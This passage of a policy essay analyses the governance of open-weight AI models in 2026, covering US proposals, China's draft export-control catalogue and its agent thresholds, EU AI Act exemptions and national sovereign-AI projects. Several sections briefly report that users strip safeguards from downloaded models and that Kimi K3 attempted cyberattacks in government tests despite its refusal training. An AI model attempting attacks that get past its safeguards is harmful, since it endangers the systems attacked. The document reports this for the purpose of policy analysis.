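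A ban on a model that is already public raises more practical problems. *Where the Weight Lies*, by Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma (2026), examines what such a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. MacCarthy is fairly confident that it could be implemented. He argues that users have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and that American law can reach both. A ban would push the model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies, even if some criminals still found it.

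He is right about the largest models. Few people have eight top accelerators at home, so removing Kimi K3 from American clouds would stop most American businesses from using it. His argument is weaker for small models and for copies people have already downloaded. Foreign sites could also keep offering the files. MacCarthy accepts that users and facilities outside American jurisdiction are the real difficulty, and he proposes cooperation with China.

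A ban of this kind would work best against law-abiding companies. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop hackers, but a much smaller one if the aim is to influence how banks and hospitals make decisions, because they usually obey the law. Even so, a government that wants to keep people involved in those decisions can regulate banks and hospitals directly, without taking a useful model away from everyone else.

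### Two proposals for more American open models

Some critics of the current policy want the United States to publish more models and test them better. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes attaching a condition to the antitrust safe harbour that the leading AI companies have requested from Congress so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation without being sued for collusion. Companies that claimed the protection would have to commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

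The schedule matters because American open releases are occasional and voluntary. A start-up choosing a model to build on does not know when, or whether, the next American version will appear, while new Qwen and DeepSeek models have come out steadily.

On safety, this would reverse the August exemption for the companies that took part. An evaluator would examine each model before publication and could delay its release. But a start-up that did not need the antitrust protection could publish without any evaluation, and so could Moonshot. The strength of the evaluations would also depend heavily on who chose the evaluator and set the standard, because the companies would be under pressure to release models they had promised to waiting customers.

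The proposal would also make it harder for the United States to join an international limit on publishing weights. Once Congress had granted legal protection in exchange for scheduled releases, and businesses had planned around those releases, a president who wanted to join would have to undo the deal. A limit on what users could delegate to those models would not require that.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) puts more emphasis on government money. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, paid only when they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Where federal agencies benefit from running their own models, they would give preference to secure American open ones. The leading closed developers could also sell distillation rights, which would let American open-weight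 companies legally train on the outputs of closed models.

Hedlin thinks the United States has the talent and computing power to remove dangerous abilities from open models and build safeguards that users cannot easily strip out. It could then spread those methods through its own releases and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The aim is worthwhile, but developers are some way from achieving it. Moonshot's filtering removed only a small part of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, and users have usually found safeguards easy to train away.

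Both proposals respond to China's lead in distributing open models. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, more than double the share that Meinhardt and colleagues reported for the year to August 2025. The two counts may use different methods, but they show clearly enough that the Chinese share is rising. The article opposes limits on American open releases because foreign users would turn to Chinese models instead.

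### How a rival would read a joint limit

Hedlin also makes a diplomatic argument. If the United States proposed joint safety rules for open-weight models but had none capable enough to be covered by them, China could reasonably see the proposal as a pretext for holding back its AI industry. If both countries published frontier models, each would give up something comparable, and agreeing would be easier.

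The events of 2026 give Chinese officials grounds for that suspicion. The administration asked American developers of closed models to submit to tests, exempted American developers of open models, and discussed cutting off Chinese developers of open models over distillation. If the United States then proposed restricting dangerous open models, officials in Beijing might well conclude that it was seeking by treaty what it had failed to achieve through trade measures, even if the Americans who drafted the proposal were sincerely worried about cyberattacks.

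American officials are suspicious of China too. A July 2026 article in Lawfare identifies a belief behind American policy that China will leave its own AI unregulated, so any rule Washington imposed on American companies would give Beijing an advantage. The article calls this a fallacy, but officials who believe it will expect China to agree to a limit and then let its companies ignore it.

MacCarthy would deal with the mistrust by applying the same safety rules to every model sold in the United States, open or closed, American or Chinese. He thinks access to the American market would give China a reason to cooperate, and that the exemption gives up this leverage. An advantage of his approach is that Washington would accept the rule for its own companies before asking Beijing to do the same. But Chinese companies that give their weights away can reach American users without formal market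 access, so the leverage applies mainly to their paid services and their dealings with American hosts.

Hedlin's symmetry could make agreement harder as well as easier. A country with successful open models has companies, investors and customers who will resist any limit on them. Nvidia and its allies had enough influence to get an exemption in August 2026, when American open models were well behind. If the government spent tens of billions of dollars helping those models catch up, it would have more to offer China in a negotiation, but it would also face much stronger domestic lobbying against a deal.

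A joint rule requiring people to approve certain decisions would be less open to these suspicions. It would apply to both an American bank using Qwen and a Chinese bank using a model from Amazon, so neither country's developers would lose customers to the other's. The two countries would still have reason to suspect each other of cheating, because one that secretly automated its banks or army might gain an advantage over the other.

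## China's draft export controls of October 2026

While the White House was exempting American open models from review, Chinese regulators were discussing whether to limit overseas access to some of their country's best models. Reuters reported on July 7, 2026, that the regulators had met with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss the limits. Tan (2026) writes in *China wants the world to use its AI* that the talks covered both open-weight and closed models. Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi gave his speech praising open source.

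Anthropic's Mythos seems to have been one cause of the talks. According to Tan, Beijing worried that someone could use such a model to find software flaws or otherwise act against Chinese interests. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, thought that as open models caught up with Mythos, China might do as the United States had done and "find them to be too dangerous to be released, especially in open form" (quoted in Shen 2026).

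Officials also worried about losing companies. Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks and in April 2026 ordered the parties to undo the deal. In August, Manus declared itself independent again. Rong (2026) argues in *No Escape Now, China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* that the case pushed China to write standing rules. New regulations on overseas investment, which Rong says govern companies' conduct, took effect on July 1. In Rong's account, the October list defines which technologies are too valuable to let leave China.

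### A draft list and a duty already in force

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On October 16, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 entries, 23 on AI and the rest on biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban exports of 14 of these technologies and require a licence for the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

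The public could comment until November 15. The ministries gave no date for the final catalogue, but they began collecting information at once. From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting any technology on the draft list. The requirement also covers exports already under way.

The duty to register applies when a company sells a listed technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign party become its owner or controller. The commerce ministry can also order registration in other cases. The form covers the exporter, the recipient, the technology's destination and intended use, and the value of the deal. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW Law Firm, said the duty extends beyond ordinary technology transfers and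 could affect investments and corporate deals. Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a Berlin consultancy, added that in most cases an export control is not an export ban.

The ministry explained where the boundary lies in answers to reporters, which CCTV News (2026) published as *The Commerce Ministry's Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue*. The test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to use ERNIE 5.0, Baidu's closed model:

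- If the bank sends its loan applications to Baidu's online service, Baidu exports no technology in the ministry's sense.
- If Baidu installs the model in the bank's own data centre, it exports a restricted technology and will need a licence once the catalogue takes effect.
- If Baidu runs the model abroad on a cloud that Baidu itself owns, the ministry considers the risk fairly controllable and offers an automatic licence.

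The controls exclude lightweight versions that run on a phone or a laptop. In all of these arrangements, the bank could let ERNIE refuse loan applications without any employee looking at them. The ministry is concerned with who holds the technology and leaves the customer to decide what to delegate.

### Thresholds that measure autonomy

According to Rong, the core technology of a large model needs an export licence if the model took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable models in the world. Training on what Chinese law calls "important data" also puts a model in this restricted category. Training on "core data", the most sensitive class, leads to a ban whatever the model's size.

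The Biden administration's Diffusion rule used the same 10<sup>26</sup> figure. On its own, that figure could miss some very large Chinese models, which need less computing because they use only a small part of their parameters at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a short word or a piece of one). Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. K3 is well over the parameter limit, which counts the whole model.

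Agents have their own thresholds. An agent technology needs a licence if it meets the conditions in any one row of this table:

| Ability | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a job into a chain of 20 or more steps | Divides the job with 80 percent accuracy and succeeds at 90 percent of the steps |
| Coordination | 60 or more agents working at once | Takes at most twice as long as a single agent, with 85 percent consistency |
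| Use of tools | 200 or more third-party tools | Picks the right tool 90 percent of the time and succeeds 90 percent of the time when combining three or more |

These numbers come close to measuring how much work someone can delegate. The planning test concerns how long an agent can work on a job before a person has to step in. The coordination test concerns how many agents can work together, and the tool test concerns how many other systems they can operate.

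The draft's threshold for planning is lower than it looks. An agent that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time will finish a 20-step job only about 12 percent of the time if one failed step ruins the job. K3 finished one in ten of the government testers' 32-step attacks, which by the same rough arithmetic implies it succeeded at about 93 percent of the steps. Hacking steps are not the same as the draft's subtasks, but agents built on published models are probably near the threshold already. Rong thinks agent products from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI could all need licences if the companies transferred the technology abroad.

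Another entry covers agents that make fast decisions in changing situations. It applies only if an agent can either plan 20 steps deep or coordinate at least 10 agents, can decide within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units, and can beat 90 percent of people on standard tests of strategic play. Rong sees this as a military control, though the engines behind Tencent's and NetEase's game-playing programs might meet the conditions too. A person takes roughly 200 milliseconds to react to a flash of light, so nobody could approve such decisions one at a time.

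Even so, a government could not simply turn these thresholds into a limit on delegation. They measure ability, and a bank can let even a very weak model refuse loans. Deciding on one application takes a few steps, a single agent and perhaps three tools, but that agent has more authority over the applicant than one with 200 tools that only drafts recommendations. The thresholds also apply only to exports, so a Chinese bank or ministry may use an agent of any ability within China.

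One of the bans depends on what an agent is for. A company could not export high-performance agents made specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, but it could apply for a licence to export the same technology for other purposes. A limit on delegation would have to draw similar distinctions, since people can use the same model to plan a holiday or a missile strike. However, the ban covers only exports, so Chinese agencies could keep using these agents whether or not a person approves each decision.

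The ministry gave keeping AI under human control as one of the draft's aims. It wants to ban exports of technology that lets AI generate and mutate malicious code, because attackers could use it against government or defence systems. Human control here means keeping a dangerous tool away from people who would misuse it.

### How the exemption treats four models

The ministries leave out any technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. Rong applies this to four of China's leading models:

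| Model | Threshold it passes | Are the weights public? | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion parameters | Yes, for the open version | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top-ten rank (it has only 1.6 trillion parameters) | Yes, under the MIT licence | Exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion parameters | No | Restricted |

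All four pass a threshold, but only the one that foreigners can't download remains subject to the controls. This makes more sense as a way to protect assets that China still has to itself than as a way to keep powerful AI from spreading. Foreigners can already download K3, so requiring a licence for it would protect nothing.

The exemption also gives companies a reason to publish their models' weights. Baidu would need a licence to install ERNIE 5.0 for the bank in Jakarta, while Moonshot could install K3 there without one. The American exemption of August had a similar effect. Both governments have therefore written rules on dangerous or valuable AI that burden closed models more than open-weight ones.

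The exemption for K3 and Qwen is a little less certain than the table suggests. DeepSeek published V4-Pro under a licence with almost no conditions, which is why Rong calls it fully public. Moonshot requires large businesses that host K3 to sign an agreement, and Alibaba wants a share of revenue from those that host Qwen. If Moonshot signs an agreement with an American cloud company, one could argue that it is licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which companies must register. The better argument is probably that the weights are public whatever the host pays, and Rong treats both models as exempt.

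The exemption also covers only what a company has made public. A developer that publishes weights usually keeps some of its training methods secret, and those would presumably still count as core technology. An engineer could therefore need a licence to give a foreign partner the unpublished training code for K3, even though the partner can download K3 for free. This is consistent with the reported travel restrictions on DeepSeek's staff in 2025.

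### Does first publication need permission?

The exemption for public models is circular. The controls stop applying once a model is public, but a model isn't public until its developer uploads the weights. If uploading requires permission, the exemption covers only models that officials have already approved. If it doesn't, any developer can escape the controls by publishing the weights.

None of the registration cases in Announcement No. 48 mentions open release, but an open licence authorises people in every country to use a model, which fits the case of licensing technology for use abroad. In its answers to reporters, the ministry explicitly listed the open-sourcing of AI technology among the exports that will qualify for automatic licences or similar help, so that a company can "basically" export as soon as it files. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports*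 (2026) also lists open-source releases as eligible for automatic licensing, which means they would still need a licence.

Two leading developers seem to have treated open releases as something to register under the interim rules. *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), an article by Yuyuan Tantian, reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. If the report is accurate, they completed registration in six days or less. The article did not name the models. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), and had an interest in making the new rules look painless.

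For now, a developer has to notify the government but does not need its approval. The announcement describes what to put on the form but includes no step for officials to approve or reject it. Once the catalogue takes effect, the developer of a model over the thresholds will need a licence, which officials promise to grant automatically. The Diffusion rule was more lenient on this point.

If a developer published weights without registering, other people could presumably pass them on without breaking the export rules, because the weights would already be public. The developer would still have exported a listed technology without telling the ministry, and officials could act against it for that.

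The promise of automatic licences may also have an exception. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer at the Dacheng firm who took part in consultations on the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply to export restricted technology but cannot export prohibited technology at all. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is on the restricted list, but AI-driven generation of malicious code is on the prohibited list. The ministry did not explain in its answers whether the prohibited entry covers a general model that can write such code. Even after Moonshot's filtering, K3.1 Pro could exploit most of the real flaws in the company's own test. If officials read the prohibited entry broadly, they might be able to forbid the release of such a model without changing the catalogue.

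Lawyers commenting in the Chinese press expect a narrower approach. Ren Qing of Global Law Office told China Daily that the additions cover only core, foundational and advanced technologies. Liu and her colleague Liu Jing said that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries over several months as the industry developed, and had accepted many of the companies' suggestions. According to Yuyuan Tantian, companies now want clearer guidance on how to comply. They have good reason to ask, since the ministry leaves exporters to judge for themselves whether they have to register.

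### A closing door, routine updating or a power in reserve

The draft alarmed people who build on Chinese models. Catherine Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the anxiety that Beijing might "pull the plug" on tools that start-ups and research institutions depend on. Yuyuan Tantian acknowledged similar talk in the markets and among foreign policy researchers. The concern was reasonable, because regulators had discussed restricting open-weight models three months earlier, the thresholds cover China's best models, and the registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement.

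Companies' later decisions are evidence against the idea that China is moving away from open weights. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 19 days after the announcement. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, but it had also withheld those of an earlier model before the draft existed.

The ministry calls the revision "a routine part of technology trade management" and says it is not aimed at any country. Officials have revised the catalogue several times since 2001, removing technologies as well as adding them. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, defends this view in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). He notes that the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and South Korea all manage technology exports, and says regular updates stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced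 work.

The draft's content is unusual, though the procedure may be routine. The ministries proposed 23 AI entries at once and started collecting registrations before anyone had commented. In the same Global Times article, the industry researcher Zhao Qiuyan calls the listing of some AI technologies a new measure against proliferation and a "new paradigm". The ministry also promises to make some exports easier among members of WAICO, the organisation that China founded in July.

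Thorbecke's article offers a different interpretation, that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can. This fits the evidence best. The automatic licences for open releases suggest that officials do not want to stop them now, but officials would have little reason to make developers file for releases they intend to approve unless they wanted the option of stopping them later. Yuyuan Tantian nearly admits this. It plays down the number of technologies under control and says the larger aim is to develop export management into a state capability, so that regulators can identify and cut off a transfer that threatens national security. The account was trying to reassure foreign customers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this aim.

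### How Beijing could stop a release

Officials could hold back the next strong model by taking open release off the list of exports that qualify for automatic licences. The ministries write the catalogue themselves and have promised to keep adjusting it, so they would probably not need a new law. Each developer would then have to persuade officials before publishing. Chinese companies would find it hard to refuse, given that the state made Meta give up Manus months after Meta announced the purchase, even though Manus had moved to Singapore.

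The state would have to stop the release of model weights before publication, because it could not take back every copy afterward. It was able to spend about eight months undoing the Manus deal because there was still a single company to take back.

The ranking test is hard to apply before a model is released. A developer can count its model's parameters before release, but it can't be sure that the model will rank in the world's top ten until outsiders have tested it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below the parameter limit, and Rong counts it as a leading model because of its rank. If a similar model is released in future, officials might not learn that its developer needed a licence until publication has already made the model exempt. They could avoid this by testing models before release, but the announcement doesn't set up such tests.

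These weaknesses are fairly easy to fix, and China already has most of what it would need to keep an international promise to hold back the most capable open models. It has definitions of those models, a filing system that developers are using, and authority over the companies that make them. This weakens the fifth premise of the argument that open models and limits on delegation conflict. China still has reasons to promote published weights, but its officials have kept the ability to prioritize other concerns.

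The same controls would do much less to support a promise to keep people in charge of decisions. Companies have to state a technology's purpose on the registration form only when the technology leaves the country. A bank in Chengdu that lets K3.1 Pro refuse its loan applicants would not have to register anything, since it exports nothing.

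## Countries that rely on open models for independence

Most governments have no company at home that could train a leading AI model, so they have to choose whose model to use. Many want AI sovereignty, the ability to use and govern AI without depending on a foreign government or company. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, suggests that "AI agency" would be a better name, because few people think a country can build everything itself. According to the memo, these governments are likely to arrange access to foreign models and also prepare a fallback of their own in case that access ends. Open weights are usually the cheapest way to prepare one.

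### What a downloaded copy protects

Suppose a tax office in Warsaw uses a closed American model to sort letters from taxpayers. The office sends the letters to a foreign company and can keep using the model only as long as that company and its government allow it. If the office instead runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the letters stay in Poland and nobody abroad can switch the model off.

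The office can also improve the model's Polish. Developers train models mostly on the biggest languages, but a national team can download the weights and continue the training on local text. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens and the Polish team adds 150 billion, the team needs only about 1 percent of the computing power used in the original training, since each token takes roughly the same amount. With a closed model, the team could continue the training only if the developer offered that service.

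The danger of being cut off became much more real in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models worldwide after a US government order. According to the Stanford memo, people abroad worried less about what the models could do than about an American "kill switch". The models came back after 19 days, but a ministry planning for the next decade can't count on the next interruption being that short.

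Open weights would have helped some users more than others. An office that used Claude Fable 5 to summarise letters could have moved to an open model fairly easily, but a security team that relied on Claude Mythos 5 to find software flaws could not have downloaded anything as good.

### National models and their foreign bases

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. As of January 2026 it listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, 50 of them for language models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the index's authors under the name consensusdrift, reports that 40 of those 50 disclose how they were made. Of those 40 teams, 17 started from scratch, 19 built on somebody else's published model and four did both.

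| Project | Country | Base model, at least in part | Developer of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM | Poland | Mistral or Mixtral | Mistral (France) |
| ALLaM | Saudi Arabia | Llama | Meta (United States) |
| Latam-GPT | Chile | Llama | Meta (United States) |
| SEA-LION | Singapore | Qwen | Alibaba (China) |
| K2-Think | United Arab Emirates | Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba (China) |

American companies supplied nearly two-thirds of the 36 base models, and Llama alone accounted for 14. Qwen accounted for only five, but four of those were new in 2025, two in Thailand and one each in the United Arab Emirates and Uganda. Four projects are too few to establish a trend, though they fit the wider move from Llama to Qwen on Hugging Face.

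A government can spread its dependence across foreign suppliers, as the United Arab Emirates has done with Chinese model weights and American computing. In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2-Think, a flagship model built on Chinese weights. The release came a few months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a data-centre project with American partners.

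Other governments are trying to avoid building on a foreign model at all. Switzerland's Apertus, Spain's ALIA and India's BharatGen are all trained from scratch, and consensusdrift lists Japan, India, Germany and Korea as countries with such projects aimed at the frontier.

Nearly all these countries also publish models. Forty-three of the 50 language-model projects have released their weights in some form or promised to. Only three, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam, are clearly closed. A rule about publishing weights would therefore affect dozens of governments as producers, although most of their models are far too weak to cause concern.

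### The European Union's open-source strategy

The European Union has gone further than most in making independence a policy. On June 3, 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic, the European Commission published *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). The Commission estimates that the EU relies on foreign providers for more than 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. It also cites spending of €264 billion a year on proprietary technology, most of it American.

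The Commission wants Europeans to develop open-source AI models "taking into account the appropriate safeguards", but it does not define that phrase. Its plans include "agentic frameworks", the software that lets a model carry out tasks by itself. Like China and the United States, the EU is therefore promoting the tools for delegating tasks to AI along with the models.

The EU also hopes for influence abroad. The European Commission's *Open source strategy* page lists AI among the European tools the Commission wants partner countries to adopt, and its *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026) propose counting how often those countries reuse EU-supported open-source software.

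The funding is modest. The Commission expects all the measures in its open-source strategy, which covers far more than AI, to need about €2 billion from public and private sources over seven years. That is roughly a thousandth of what Europeans spend each year on the technology the strategy is meant to replace. For open AI models, the annexes list €50 million from the EU's research programme and €20 million towards OpenEuroLLM, which is building models for all 24 official EU languages.

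By November, the Commission seemed less interested in building top models. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* that the Commission was by then concentrating on industrial uses of AI, and argues that its open-source policy should be more binding. If European factories and hospitals adopt AI faster than Europeans can build it, many will presumably run foreign weights.

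Some of the Commission's plans could make supervision easier, however. A proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would define four levels of sovereignty for cloud services, based on factors such as where the machines are and who controls the software. Governments would have to decide which level each public use requires. A Polish agency could avoid relying on American companies by running an open model on a European cloud instead of its own servers. The cloud provider would then hold some record of the agency's use, and a European court could demand that record.

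### Where the AI Act's exemptions stop

The EU's AI Act contains two exemptions for open source, one for general-purpose models and another for the systems that people build with them.

The EU's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that open-source developers are exempt from all three duties but must still comply with copyright law and summarise their training data. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* says that to qualify, they must publish the model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use, and may not make money from it. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* adds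 that a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires services with many users to get extra permission. An open-weight model can therefore fall outside the exemption even though anyone can download it.

This exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission may put a model in that class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure in both the American Diffusion rule and China's draft. The developer must then notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure, and the Commission's *General FAQ* says that this includes open-source developers. The White House's August framework, by contrast, exempted open models even if they were as capable as the closed ones it covered.

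The exemption for systems does not cover those put into service for a high-risk purpose, or those that fall under the AI Act's bans or transparency rules. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act as amended in July, shows these limits.

| Case | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Open-source model without systemic risk | Exempt from most paperwork; copyright duties and the training summary remain |
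| Open-source model with systemic risk | No exemption; safety and security duties apply |
| Open-source system for an ordinary use | Outside the Act, unless the bans or transparency rules apply |
| Open-source system for a high-risk use | The high-risk rules apply |
| A person using AI for purely private purposes | No duties as a user |

Credit assessment is one of the high-risk uses, so a bank in Warsaw that uses an open model to decide loan applications must follow the high-risk rules even though the model is open. Those rules require effective human oversight, which is weaker than requiring an employee to approve every refusal. Still, they show that a government can promote open models while regulating the decisions people delegate to them. The Act places no duties on someone who runs an agent on a laptop for private purposes, which leaves a gap.

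The high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act are still untested. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit, employment and law enforcement, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that developers' duties for general-purpose models continue without a pause.

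The amendment also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers must take reasonable measures to prevent this and to correct misuse. The lawmakers wrote that what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributed the system, and gave open-source releases as the example. Businesses and other professional users break the Act if they use AI to make this material, even if they first had to remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. Purely private use is again outside the Act's duties for users, though criminal law may cover it.

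### Mistral Large 4

The EU's best home-grown option comes from Mistral, a Paris company that the Commission's strategy describes as a sovereign alternative to closed systems. Its Large 4 model has a trillion parameters. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained it for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, using text in more than 160 languages.

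Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on October 6 and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before releasing the weights. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the release on October 29. A European developer gave officials access to a strong open model before publishing it, which the American framework did not call for American developers to do.

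Large 4 very probably exceeds the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Its training would have reached that threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, in two months if each of the 4,000 chips averaged about 480 trillion operations per second. That is around a fifth of the rated peak for chips of this kind, and developers usually achieve a higher share. Mistral would then have the same safety duties as the developer of a closed model, even if Large 4's licence is permissive.

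Mistral released its previous model under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, but Franzen expected custom terms for the new one. Three days after the preview began, Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) found the licence still listed as "coming soon". The Commission's strategy uses a definition of open source that forbids discrimination against any group or field of use, and custom terms could easily fail that test. A licence that barred banks from letting the model refuse loans by itself would also fail, so a developer can't use the licence to limit delegation and still have the model count as open source under that definition.

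Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, with a score of 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 against 40 percent for Z.AI's GLM-5.3. About a week later, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro and reported a score of 65.7 percent. The two companies may have run the test differently, but the gap is large. Europe has a respectable open model, but it is still some way behind the best Chinese one.

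Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate it measured among open models. This is weak evidence of safety, because Kimi K3 refused 94 percent on the same measure, yet its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack when British and American government testers examined it.

### Is this independence?

Critics object that a country building on foreign weights has only changed suppliers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that "uncritical adoption" of Chinese open models would replace dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones. A country can keep using a model it has downloaded, but it still depends on a developer such as Alibaba to release newer versions.

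The supply of open models looked uncertain in 2026. Meta said that its new Muse Spark model was unsuitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba withheld the weights of some of its best models. consensusdrift points out that many national projects would need new models to build on if this trend continued. It hasn't quite continued, because Moonshot, Mistral and Amazon all published large models in the autumn. But no government outside China and the United States had much say in most of these decisions to release or withhold models.

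A country also needs more than weights. The Centre for Future Generations notes that an organisation using an open model has to supply its own servers, safety tools and engineers, or buy them. It estimates that Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each vacancy in advanced AI engineering, and 5 to 6 percent of the world's AI computing power. Even Large 4, trained in Europe by a European company, ran on American chips.

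The objection is right that a country depends on the publisher for future improvements, but it undervalues the copy the country already has. If the publisher of an open model loses interest, the country can keep using that copy, whereas a supplier of closed models can cut off a service already in use. The tax office in Warsaw could go on sorting letters for years with the same weights, retraining them when the tax law changed. The model would slowly fall behind newer ones, but the office would have time to find another.

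How much independence an open model gives a country depends on the task. The Stanford memo distinguishes uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need frontier models, and finds that many governments haven't worked out which of their plans fall into each group. An old open model gives a country a good deal of independence in routine administration but very little in defending a power grid against the newest attacks, for which it will still want access to the best closed models.

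A country is also safer with several suppliers, particularly if they are rivals. Singapore can use Qwen if Washington persuades American companies to stop publishing models, and Gemma or Mistral if Beijing stops Alibaba. It would be hurt most if both governments restricted publication at once, as they would under a joint agreement.

### What these countries could do to an agreement

If publishing the most capable weights were banned, the United States and China would still have their own leading labs. Other countries would lose their best source of new models and have to rent access from companies that the US or Chinese government could order to cut them off. Even if the ban was a sincere response to cyberattacks, it would look to countries such as Indonesia and Brazil like an agreement between two suppliers to stop giving models away.

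These governments also worry less about the danger that would justify the ban. The Stanford memo finds that debates about AI sovereignty rarely concern cyberattacks, pathogens or rogue agents, which many governments regard as remote compared with dependence and economic growth. The memo suggests this could change if widely available models caused serious harm across borders, for example by disabling critical infrastructure. Until then, American and Chinese negotiators would be asking these governments to give up something they value in exchange for protection they haven't asked for.

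How many countries would have to agree depends on when the limit applies. If it stops a model before publication, only states with a capable developer need to take part, because no one else can copy the weights yet. Once the weights are public, any country can host them. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes fit on an ordinary hard drive. If the United States and China ordered their own sites to delete K3, a single site in a third country could keep offering it worldwide.

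Governments may make such copies as a precaution. In its strategy, the European Commission plans to mirror the source code and software packages that Europe depends on most, so that nobody abroad can cut off access to them. The Commission did not propose this to defeat safety rules, and it doesn't mention model weights. But a government worried about a repeat of what happened in June 2026 would have good reason to mirror weights too.

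Few states can publish strong models of their own, but the number is growing. Mistral needed 4,000 chips for Large 4. Each of the "AI gigafactories" the Commission plans would have the computing power of at least 75,000 advanced AI chips, so training a similar model would use about a twentieth of one for two months. Korea, Japan and India have similar ambitions. Any of them would gain from holding out, because the remaining publishers would attract more users and talent as others stopped. Washington could threaten to withhold chips from a holdout, but that would confirm the fear that led the country to want its own model.

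A negotiator could try to win these countries' consent by offering them something in exchange. The Stanford memo discusses a bargain in which the United States guarantees access to its frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. According to the memo, this has the best prospects with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, while others probably would not trust an American guarantee. Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026) summarises a proposal to include carefully evaluated open-weight models in American AI exports to countries concerned about sovereignty. Such a model is a more convincing guarantee than a promise of access because nobody can revoke it. But a limit on publication would rule out this guarantee for the models these countries want most.

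A limit on delegation would require much less of these countries. Poland could keep PLLuM while requiring a person to approve loan refusals, and no foreign government would gain the power to switch the model off. Such a rule also relates more closely to risks these governments already recognise. In poorer countries, according to the Stanford memo, those risks include AI displacing people in informal work and lowering the value of their labour in global supply chains. Their governments might accept a rule that keeps people in certain jobs more readily than one about pathogens. But a country with too few doctors or tax inspectors may have the strongest reasons to delegate that work to AI.

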